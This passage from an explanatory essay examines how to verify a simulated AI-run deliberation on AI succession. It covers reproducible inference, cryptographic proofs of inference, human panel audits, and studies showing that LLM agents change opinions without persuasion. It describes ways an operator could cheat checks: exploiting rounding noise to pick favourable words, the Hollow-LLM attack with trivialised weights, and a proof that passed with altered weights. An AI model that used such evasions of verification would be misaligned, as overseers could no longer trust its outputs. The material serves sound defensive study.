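Another approach, from Cankaya, is to record the conditions of the original run and reproduce its rounding exactly. This requires knowing the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and the batch size at each step. With those fixed, ordinary software gave bit-for-bit identical results, except for a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicted the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU without a single wrong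 bit in the tested parts of a small model. An inspector could therefore recheck a sub-debate without owning the operator's hardware.

Inspectors who can't get an exact match can allow for some noise. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers, and more than 98% of tokens then match. Their method needs at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, so it would quickly catch an operator who switched to a cheaper model.

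It is less reassuring about small manipulations. If a sub-debate is 10,000 tokens long, a 2% allowance covers 200 places where rounding alone could explain a different word. At each one, an operator might be able to choose whichever word helps the preferred side. Cankaya similarly warns that unexplained rounding errors give a cheat plausible deniability, and that statistical tests can limit the room for abuse but not remove it.

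### Proofs that need only one operator

Refereed delegation requires a second operator to run the simulation too, which someone has to pay for. Proof systems let a single untrusted operator convince a verifier that the simulation was run as described, even though the verifier reads only a small part of the evidence.

Reading a few parts of an ordinary transcript would not be enough to check it. If the operator has falsified one of the 59,049 sub-debates, a reader who opens a few at random will probably miss it, and the false one may read well even if they do open it. Proof systems avoid this problem by having the operator encode the record so that a change in one place alters the encoded version almost everywhere.

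The encoding uses polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose the record consists of 59,049 numbers, one per sub-debate. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 59,048 passes through all of them, and the operator can calculate its value at many other points. Arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹ provides about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ points. Changing one of the original numbers produces a different polynomial that agrees with the old one at no more than 59,048 of those points, so comparing the two at one random point would miss the change with a probability below 3 in 100 trillion.

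However, the verifier does not have the correct polynomial to compare against, and wants to know whether the operator followed the program. Interactive proofs solve this by turning the program's rules into equations, and the equations into claims about very large sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the standard way to check such a claim, the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the operator claims that a polynomial *f* in 16 variables sums to *v* over all 65,536 ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

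1. The operator sends a polynomial *g* in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*.
2. The verifier picks a random number *r*. The operator must now defend the claim that the sum with the first variable set to *r* equals *g*(*r*), which has one variable fewer.
3. After 16 rounds, all that remains is a claim about the value of *f* at one random point. The verifier checks this against data to which the operator committed at the start.

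If *v* is false, the correct *g* fails the first check, so the operator has to send an incorrect one. The correct and incorrect polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random *r* almost certainly leaves the operator defending another false claim. This continues until the last round, where the verifier can see that the claim is false.

A probabilistically checkable proof replaces the back-and-forth between operator and verifier with one long, encoded proof, which the operator writes out and the verifier reads in a few random places. If the claim is false, anything the operator writes will fail this test with at least some fixed probability, such as one half. Forty independent tests then leave less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false claim. The operator commits to the whole proof with a Merkle tree before the verifier chooses where to read, so the operator can't change the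 proof to suit those choices. Zero-knowledge versions also keep chosen inputs private, which would let an operator prove that the announced simulator produced the record without publishing the simulator's weights.

### What proofs cost

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. In late 2026, Xia and colleagues found published slowdowns of 24 to about 1,000 times, and measured slowdowns of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

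Early systems also proved only one pass through the model, which produces a single new token. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took over 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues note that, at that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove the generation of a whole text at once. Their system handles 86 tokens a minute for a small, 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, and a verifier can check the result in under four seconds. Spreading the work over several machines can raise the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. *NanoZK* (2026) also divides the work, producing a separate proof for each layer of the model and linking the proofs with hashes.

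The company Attestable reports a much higher speed, 53 tokens a second on one GPU for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review by the consultancy noze, reports that the system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Attestable had not named its proof system by then, so outsiders could not assess how hard a proof would be to forge. That matters a great deal if the proof is meant to convince people who distrust the operator.

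If each of the 59,049 sub-debates runs to 10,000 tokens, the bottom level contains about 590 million tokens. One machine proving 86 tokens a minute would need 13 years. At Attestable's speed, if it can be sustained, one GPU would need about four months and a hundred GPUs less than two days. A simulator of humanity would presumably be a much larger model, but proving a long simulation in full no longer seems absurd.

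The operator can also save work by committing to everything during the run and later proving only what inspectors request, which Xia and colleagues call "commit first, prove later". Proofs for 300 random sub-debates would take 24 days at 86 tokens a minute. Random sampling would probably miss the pivotal sub-debates, so inspectors could add any they suspect are pivotal.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation much further. The operator commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals a few along random paths from output to input. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof. But the inspector has to assume that different models produce recognisably different intermediate values, so the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one.

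A full proof may cover a slightly different debate from the one in the record. Full proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the prover first converts the model's rounded decimals into integers, and the converted model may produce a different word where two are nearly tied. The simplest solution is to run the reflection with the converted model from the start.

A proof also covers only what its designers encoded. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked public version of zkLLM and found that the proof still passed after they changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

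### A certified run of the wrong model

Even a sound proof that the right weights were used does not establish what those weights do. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can keep a model's announced design and number of parameters but choose weights that make most of the calculation trivial. The provider then does only as much computation as a much smaller model would need, and every proof is still valid.

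An operator could similarly advertise a very large simulator but run one that is much less capable than its advertised size suggests. The remedy is to publish a fingerprint of the weights and require every other test of the simulator, such as a comparison with human panels, to use weights with that fingerprint. The model's size then matters much less, because the simulator that passed the tests is the one that ran the reflection.

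Certifying the run does not make the simulation faithful if the simulator failed those tests. If its devout participants drop their religious objection to succession too easily, two hostile governments could still both run the simulation and agree on every bit of the output. A referee who reran the sub-debate would see the participants drop the objection again, because the rerun uses the same simulator, and a proof of the run would pass in seconds. Finding the error would require comparing the simulated participants with real believers.

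## Comparing a sample of simulated sub-debates with human panels

Outsiders can give real believers the same brief as the simulated ones, let them argue, and see whether they drop their objection to AI succession as quickly. Doing this for a sample of sub-debates gives direct evidence of how faithful the simulation is. In the invented case, which has 59,049 sub-debates at the bottom level, they might manage a few hundred comparisons if each panel needs a day of discussion.

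### How a panel check works

Once the operator has committed to the record, the check could go as follows:

1. A public lottery picks the sub-debates, say 300 of them.
2. For each one, the testers recruit twelve people who resemble the simulated participants in religion, politics, age and whatever else the brief specifies.
3. The panel members read the brief, but not the simulated transcript or verdict, and privately write down their opinions.
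4. They debate for a day under the same rules as the simulated participants, then vote.
5. The testers compare the two verdicts, the vote counts, who changed their minds and the reasons they gave.

Panel members should not consult AI systems during the day. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of the people who discussed policy with a language model said the conversation had changed their views. The six models tested, each from a different company, had very similar effects. A panel that asks a chatbot for arguments might therefore agree with the simulator because both rely on similar models, even if the chatbot comes from another company.

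At a noise ceiling of 80%, even a perfectly faithful simulator would differ from the panel on about 60 of the 300 briefs, so a single disagreement doesn't show that anything is wrong. It is more useful to call a sub-debate faulty if most of the human panels that could discuss its brief would reach the opposite verdict.

Finding faults in this sense takes several panels per brief. Suppose testers use five and go by the majority. If 89% of possible panels would agree with the simulator, three or more of the five will disagree only about 1% of the time, or about three false alarms in 300 briefs. But if only 60% would agree, the false alarm rate is 32%, so close questions need many more panels. Even five panels per brief would require 1,500 panels and 18,000 people.

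### Comparing reasons

A human panel and a simulated one might both vote nine to three for AI rule, but for different reasons. The humans might favor it because their descendants could revoke it, and the simulated participants because they think AI systems govern better. That difference will matter as soon as the panels are given a brief on whether AI rule should become permanent.

Political scientists have a measure that covers part of this. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applies it to groups of language models. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank the policy options, both before and after they deliberate. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) combines the gaps between these two correlations:

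DRI = 1 − (2/*n*ₚ) Σ |ρ(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − ρ(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|

Here *C* stands for a participant's ratings, *P* for their ranking of the options, ρ for the correlation, and *n*ₚ for the number of pairs. If the average gap is 0.2, the index is 0.6. A group scores close to 1 if each pair of participants agrees about as much on policies as on the considerations, even if the group as a whole disagrees on what to do.

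Testers can calculate the index for the human panel and the simulated one. A large difference would suggest that the simulator gets the connection between reasons and conclusions wrong, even where the votes match. But the index doesn't measure which considerations people find convincing. Two groups with opposite reasons can get the same score, so testers should also compare the ratings statement by statement.

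Whoever runs the comparison should also collect reasons in people's own words, because a fixed list leaves out anything its writers didn't think of. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models to simulate people and found that only 11 included any free text. If real panels keep raising an objection that no simulated participant ever mentions, the simulator has a fault that vote counts might never reveal. The transcripts can also mislead, because simulated participants may change their positions without the other participants' arguments causing the change (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026).

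### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the testers find no faulty sub-debates among the 300. If a share π of the whole record is faulty, a sample of *n* contains no faulty sub-debates with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on π is the value that makes this probability 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the general formula for this limit, 1 − α^(1/*n*), for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. For *n* = 300, the limit is 0.99%.

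The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the fault rate below about 1%, which still allows about 590 faulty sub-debates out of 59,049. Lowering the limit to 59 faulty sub-debates would take a clean sample of about 3,000.

Whether 590 faults matter depends on how the claims combine. Under the two-out-of-three rule, if every correct verdict were unfavourable to AI succession, 590 false verdicts would be too few to make the conclusion favourable, since that would take 1,024. But if real people would have rejected AI succession only narrowly, far fewer could reverse the conclusion. In the extreme case, a single wrong sub-debate reverses it, and the sample has only about a 0.5% chance of including that sub-debate. To have a 95% chance of including it, the testers would have to check more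 than 56,000 sub-debates.

These limits also assume that the testers recognise every fault they sample. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects before reading much into a report of "no adverse effects". If the panels expose only half of the faulty sub-debates they examine, the limit doubles to 2%, or about 1,180 sub-debates, which is more than the 1,024 needed to reverse even a wholly unfavourable record.

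Sampling sub-debates cannot reveal questions that the simulation left out. If the simulated participants never considered that people might lose the skills to govern themselves, the lottery cannot draw a sub-debate about it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard for US public companies, warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. Auditors who suspect that a company has left purchases out of its books start from its later payments and check whether the purchases they paid for were recorded. Testers could similarly give human panels the conclusion without the tree, ask which questions they would want settled first, and look for those questions in the record.

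### Spending panels where they matter most

Most sub-debates could go either way without changing the conclusion, so a purely random sample uses most of its panels on questions that hardly matter. Auditors have a similar problem. Under the PCAOB standard, they individually examine any item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate, and sample from the rest.

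The direction of an error matters too. *Doing More With Less* (2025) ranks mistakes in election counts by how they affect the outcome. The worst is recording a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner, while the reverse mistake means that the winner did better than reported. If the simulated reflection accepts AI succession, and favourable verdicts in sub-debates can only help the claims that depend on them, testers can likewise concentrate on favourable verdicts, because a human panel that accepts what the simulated participants rejected would only strengthen the conclusion.

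Outsiders can calculate which sub-debates are pivotal if the operator publishes the tree and the rule for combining claims. If every favourable claim rests on two favourable subclaims and one unfavourable one, and two favourable subclaims are enough to support it, the conclusion has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pivotal sub-debates. Testers could check them all with 1,024 panels. If they have 300 panels and use 200 on pivotal sub-debates, they have about a 20% chance of including any particular one, compared with 0.5% if they choose all 300 sub-debates at random.

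However, this calculation assumes the rest of the record is correct. If two false verdicts reverse the conclusion only together, neither is pivotal, so a list of pivotal sub-debates leaves out both. The simulator also generated the tree, and with it the set of questions the conclusion depends on. A verdict from the 80th simulated year that reappears in thousands of later briefs may also have more influence than its place in the tree suggests.

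Testers could instead sample more heavily where the simulator is unsure. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to collect human answers mainly where a model is unsure and still get valid confidence intervals. Because the chances of selection are then unequal, the tester weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its chance. In a uniform sample of 300, each comparison stands for about 197 sub-debates. A sub-debate with a tenth of the usual chance would stand for about 1,970, more than 3% of the record, so the estimate would change considerably depending on whether it was drawn. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that this kind of sampling can give very noisy results when the uncertainty scores are poor.

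The simulator's confidence scores may well be a poor guide to which sub-debates need human panels. A simulator that misunderstands devout people may be confident in its mistake, and the religious sub-debates would then get fewer panels. The operator is no better placed to choose, because it has an interest in the simulation passing. Half of the panels could reasonably be assigned by public lottery and the rest by opponents of the conclusion. The opponents' choices can expose a fault, but testers should exclude them from any estimate of the overall fault rate, because opponents will pick the verdicts that look most doubtful.

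Election officials can fall back on a full hand count if a sample of ballots doesn't support the reported outcome. Verified Voting (2022), a US organisation that promotes verifiable elections, explains that a risk-limiting audit stops once it finds strong evidence for that outcome. If miscounting has produced the wrong winner, the audit will very probably lead to a full hand count that corrects the result. The equivalent for the simulated reflection would be to give every sub-debate to a human panel. This would take about 709,000 people deliberating for a day each, which governments could conceivably pay for. But it wouldn't settle the matter as a hand count settles an election, because the panels would all start from briefs that the simulator wrote, whereas ballots come from the voters.

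### Correcting the simulator's average

So far the panels have only been looking for faults. They can also correct the simulator's figures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining many cheap machine predictions with a few reliable measurements. To estimate an average, one takes the average prediction over all cases and adds the average difference between measurement and prediction on the cases measured:

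θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ))

Here, *f*(*X*) is the simulated verdict on a brief *X* (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), and *Y* is a human panel's verdict on the same brief. The first sum covers all *N* = 59,049 sub-debates, and the second covers the *n* = 300 in the sample. θ̂ estimates the share of sub-debates in which human panels would accept the claim.

Suppose the simulated participants accept 70% of the claims in both the whole record and the sample. In 58 of the 300 comparisons, the human panel rejects a claim the simulated participants accepted, and in 22 it accepts one they rejected. The average difference is (22 − 58)/300, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share human panels would accept is 58%. The individual differences have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.5/√300, or about 6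 points.

One panel per brief is enough for this purpose because chance differences between panels tend to cancel out in the average. With a noise ceiling of 80%, chance could explain about 60 of the 80 disagreements, but if the simulator were faithful, the disagreements would split about evenly between the two directions.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. Its estimate is right on average, however bad the predictions are. If the simulated participants accept too readily, comparing them with the panels will show by how much. The main condition is that the simulator's errors are alike in the checked and unchecked cases, which is why a lottery decides which cases to check.

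The simulator may add very little to the panels, though. In the worked case, 174 of the 300 human panels accept the claim, which is also 58%, and their verdicts alone give a margin of 5.6 points, compared with 5.7 from the basic formula. Mozer describes an improved version that gives the predictions less weight when they track the measurements less closely. Here it would give the simulator a weight of about 0.48 and reduce the margin to 5.0 points. All 59,049 simulated verdicts would then narrow the margin about as much as 74 extra panels would.

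The gains in real surveys are similar or smaller. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. For estimates of averages, models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding 7 to 12% more respondents would have. Language models that simulated the respondents improved it less.

Averages also hide where the errors are. Suppose that 30% of the sub-debates concern religion, and that the simulator overstates acceptance by 40 points on those and not at all on the rest. The average error is again 12 points. Subtracting 12 from every estimate gives the right overall figure, but leaves the religious estimate 28 points too high and the others 12 points too low. Mozer shows that a single pooled correction can bias comparisons between groups in this way, and that collecting more data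 doesn't help. Correcting each group separately solves the problem, with more panels in groups where the differences between simulated and human results vary most. The testers won't know which groups those are before the first panel meets, but a small pilot would give them a first estimate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies this planning problem for survey questions.

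Even knowing the average acceptance rate exactly would not settle whether the conclusion is right. Under the two-out-of-three rule, 1,024 well-placed verdicts are enough to secure either acceptance or rejection, so an acceptance rate anywhere between about 2% and 98% is compatible with either conclusion. If the unfavourable 42% were scattered at random, ten rounds of majority voting would almost certainly still produce acceptance. But errors about religion, for instance, would probably cluster under the claim that a handover does not wrong the people who lose control. The corrected figure of 58% measures how readily real panels accept claims in general, but the decision may depend on whether they would accept a few particular ones.

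### Participants from the simulated year 200

If the 300 sampled sub-debates are spread evenly over 300 simulated years, about ten will come from the first decade and a third from after year 200. No living person holds the beliefs of a participant in year 200. That participant may never have met anyone who thinks humans should command armies, and may find the idea as strange as most people now find duelling. A panel today can suppose it shares this background and reason from there, but this only tests what the panel thinks would follow from those beliefs, which may differ from what people who held them would conclude.

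The easiest remedy is a longer briefing, which would reduce simple misunderstandings, for example about how AI systems came to run cities and what happened when one failed. But two centuries of earlier sub-debates, at 10,000 tokens each, come to about 390 million tokens, or roughly ten years of full-time reading. The panel would have to rely on a summary, and if the simulator wrote it, the panel would be accepting the simulator's selection of what mattered. Even a perfect summary would not test whether real people would have come to hold the beliefs it describes.

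With weeks to prepare, panel members could live together, practise the customs of the period and argue through the earlier disputes themselves. Preparation affects how groups reason. *How Deliberation Happens* applied the Deliberative Reason Index to 19 deliberative forums and found that the rise in the index depended most on building a group with shared norms of deliberation.

Preparing the panel may create the agreement that the comparison is supposed to test. If ten minutes with a chatbot can change people's views, several weeks of material from the simulator might persuade a panel of almost anything. Testers could have an independent team write the material, or prepare a second group for a different imagined history and see whether its members believe it just as readily. People who can spend weeks on this are also unlikely to be typical of the population.

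Testers can avoid the problem by checking only the early layers, where the participants still think much like people now. This is a good way to reject a simulator, because if it misrepresents believers in year 5, there is little reason to trust its account of their descendants. Passing is much weaker evidence, since the statistical guarantee covers only the years from which the lottery draws. Wei and Zhu state that prediction-powered inference doesn't justify extending results to a different population, and people 200 years into a reflection are a different population. If a fault rate of 1% doubled every fifty years, it would reach 16% by year 200, and panels on the first decade wouldn't reveal that increase, however many were held.

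A more ambitious plan divides the 300 years into sixty short steps, each overlapping the next by a year or so. The first set of panels starts from present beliefs, and each later set starts from the conclusions of the set before it. Each panel then has to judge only a small change, and the overlaps show whether neighbouring steps are consistent. But the panels for year 200 would still consist of people alive today, who would have to imagine everything that came before. Small errors could also add up. If the simulator makes people one percentage point too favourable in each step, a test with 300 panels per step (18,000 in total) and a margin of error of about 6 points would probably not detect it, yet the slant could reach 60 points after sixty steps.

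### Judging a step out of context

All of these checks rely on people being able to judge one sub-debate without knowing the whole reflection. Researchers who work on factored cognition study a closely related question, whether people can solve a complex problem by dividing it into small, self-contained tasks, each done by someone who may know nothing about the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument this way.

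The arguments concerned film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, given the evidence shown. The researchers accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimates passed a threshold at every step.

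The researchers analysed 49 arguments and collected 2,722 judgements. Without an argument, people did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, and with other settings accuracy fell as low as 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

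The judges' mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and judges who saw only those could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Under one setting, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

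A panel in a simulated reflection could make the same mistake. Suppose it reads in its brief that AI systems have run several cities "well" for decades, but an earlier sub-debate had defined "well" as rising income, without considering whether residents could still vote the system out. The panel might endorse AI rule for reasons that a reader of the full record would reject. The simulated participants have the same brief, so they might endorse it too, in which case the comparison would show a match.

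People who discuss a full brief for a day have much more time and information than Ought's judges, who could not question one another. But Ought had an expert who had read the whole review and could say which claims were true, and no one will have read the whole reflection. Ought's rule of rejecting an argument if any step fails would be unusable at this scale. The rule led Ought to reject more than half of the true claims when the arguments averaged about four steps. The invented case has 88,573 claims and sub-debates, so if judges wrongly rejected one sound step in a thousand, a flawless record would still fail at about 89 places.

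Testers can at least measure how much context matters by giving three groups of panels different material. The first group would get the ordinary brief. The second would also get the full transcripts of the sub-debates the brief relies on. The third would get all of this plus a critic who has searched the record for anything the brief leaves out. If the second and third groups reach different verdicts from the first, the brief is missing something important, and the first group's agreement with the simulator is weak evidence that people with the full context would agree too.

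## How present language models compare with real deliberating groups

No one has yet tested a long simulated reflection against human panels, but researchers have compared language models with real deliberations on a small scale. In the closest test, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Chaemin Jang and colleagues checked whether simulated citizens start with the opinions that real citizens hold, whether discussion is what changes those opinions, and whether the changes match those in a real deliberative poll. The six models studied were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6-sol from OpenAI, Claude-Haiku-5.5 from Anthropic, Qwen-3.8-flash from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V4.1.

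### Simulated citizens and national surveys

The survey test used 640 invented Korean personas, each with an age, sex, education, region and short life story. Each model played one persona at a time and privately chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys, such as whether environmental protection should come before economic growth.

GPT-6-sol's answers differed from real respondents' answers by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. They were also far too uniform. Nearly all of its personas preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61% of real respondents did. The personas were no better than guesswork at showing how groups differ. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as older and younger people, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and reversed it 51 times. No other model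 got the direction right more than 51 times.

GPT-6-sol's average error per question was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts about each persona. Adding the full life story brought no further improvement, with an error of 31. Personas of the same sex, age group, education and region also resembled each other too closely. On the original questionnaires, two of them picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. A simulated panel of twelve might therefore agree too much before deliberation begins.

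Always taking a persona's most likely answer could explain part of the uniformity, but the model's probabilities must also have been wrong. The average error stayed at 31 points when the researchers drew answers at random according to those probabilities.

### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys at the start, after receiving study materials, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from respondents' records from the first survey, sampled to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then discussed the issue in groups of six for three rounds.

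| | Start | After reading | After discussion | After writing alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | not tested |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

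Among members of the real panel who chose a side, the share in favour of resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. For the six models, that share began anywhere between 29% and 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 percentage points, whereas the panel's support rose slightly after it went through its study materials.

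The panel's figure stayed steady even though the share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% of them did so at the start, depending on the model.

The agents were better at reproducing which groups disagreed. The researchers looked at 21 pairs of groups, such as supporters of different parties, whose real starting opinions differed by more than five points. Each model correctly identified the more favourable group in at least 17 of the pairs. But the models' estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

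All six models could name the real outcome when asked directly. To see whether this knowledge affected the simulation, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant, changing the place names and removing the date. In the repeat, no model came more than two points closer to the real panel. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%, although the arguments were the same.

### Agents that change their minds alone

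The last column of the table comes from a control that Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue. In an ordinary simulated discussion, six agents take turns speaking and each can read everything said so far. In the sealed version, the same agents write the same number of turns, but each can read only its own. If the agents persuade one another, the two versions should end differently.

The researchers ran the survey questions both with and without discussion among the agents, starting with three agents on each side. The two versions mostly ended with similar splits. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on a given side at the end differed by less than half an agent. With GPT-6-sol, both versions of the question on environmental protection ended with an average of 5.7 agents out of six on the same side. Discussion did have some effect, mainly on the one question that really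 divided GPT-6-sol's personas, where the averages were 2.5 with discussion and 1.95 without. But about as many agents changed sides without discussion as with it.

Random variation does not explain the drift. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents the survey question again, without letting them write anything, changed 16% of the answers but left the groups close to an even split. When the agents wrote, the groups moved towards similar endpoints on six of seven questions, whether their members had all begun in favour, all against, or evenly divided. On five of the seven, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' endpoints.

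Something similar happens with factual questions. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) looked at exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. Only 3,277 of 5,200 answers stayed the same when a copy reconsidered its answer without seeing the other copies' answers.

Inspectors of a simulated reflection could use the same control. If the twelve participants who debated AI rule in the 140th year still vote nine to three when none of them can read the others' words, their exchange probably did not produce the verdict. This test needs the simulator but no human panel, so inspectors could apply it to far more than 300 sub-debates. A matching vote would not be conclusive, because people with the same brief might think of the same arguments on their own. Nobody has run a sealed monologue with real people, and the Shin-Kori panel's overall split barely changed during its three days of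 discussion.

Small changes to the prompt had much larger effects than the other agents did. When nothing reminded the agents of their starting position, 40 to 50% changed sides, depending on the model. A single line restating the position in the first round cut this to between 0 and 27%. Agents kept their positions mostly because of their own earlier statements. In one run with GPT-6-sol, no agent abandoned a side it had argued for at the start, but 47% did when the researchers hid the agent's own statements before surveying it. Hiding a like-minded agent's statements made no difference.

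The researchers also gave each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Across all six models, 81 to 93% switched when the argument was labeled as their own, compared with 10 to 57% when it was attributed to another participant.

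No human group took this test, and real people may also trust experts more than strangers. But a real person would usually know that they had not just argued for the opposite side. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were trying to be consistent, had persuaded themselves, or were treating the text as an instruction.

This makes the wording of the briefs very important in a long simulation. If a devout participant's brief includes the line "you opposed AI rule in the last debate", her objection might last for generations, but without that line it might disappear within a day. Neither result would be evidence of what real believers would do.

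### Good discussion without persuasion

A reader of the transcripts would probably not suspect any of this. Political scientists score debates with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how well speakers justify their positions, whether they appeal to the common good, and how respectful they are. Jang and colleagues had two other models apply these ratings to GPT-6-sol's debates and check whether each statement responded to an earlier point. The share of statements that responded to one rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. By the end, the average agent had given about four distinct reasons, and 76% of agents had given reasons for both sides.

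Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well for justification and respect as groups in which many did. In groups where 47% of the agents switched, statements averaged 1.94 out of 3 for justification and 1.25 out of 2 for respect. Where restating or arguing positions had kept every agent from switching, the averages were 1.98 and 1.95. Sealed monologues also scored slightly higher than real exchanges on justification, although the agents had nobody to answer. A language model can write a thoughtful, courteous reply whether or not anything in the discussion affects its next vote.

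The scores are not very reliable. When two of the researchers independently rated a sample of 105 statements, their agreement on justification was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system that simulates ethics committees. Two panels of six personas, four of whom sat on both, debated who should get scarce ventilators. Each panel voted four to two for the same policy, but with different supporters and different reasons. A nurse persona voted differently on the second panel, apparently because a new legal adviser had warned about the consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. But without repeated runs or a sealed monologue, we cannot tell from the transcript whether the nurse would have changed her vote anyway.

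### Other tests of opinion change

The Korean study does not show the best that language models can do. The researchers switched off reasoning, the extra text a model can generate before it answers. Several of the models were small versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-Haiku-5.5. Three rounds of short statements replaced three days of expert presentations, questions and moderated discussion. The study's questions all concerned policy rather than ethics.

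Five facts per person is also very little information. That would explain why an agent misjudged a particular individual, but it explains less well why the results for the whole panel were wrong. A model that captured how opinion varied with those five facts could still have predicted the overall split roughly correctly.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested five other models against *America in One Room*, the 2019 deliberative poll. They had each model play participants based on 13 facts about each person, and compared the personas' opinions before and after a balanced briefing. On questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly, real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times as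 much. It hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's personas and rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's.

The real participants also talked to one another and questioned experts, so the comparison is not quite fair. Wali and Tayyab got stronger evidence from a second test, in which they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Reading such articles is unlikely to make real people less hostile to the other party, so much of the apparent change in attitude must come from the procedure.

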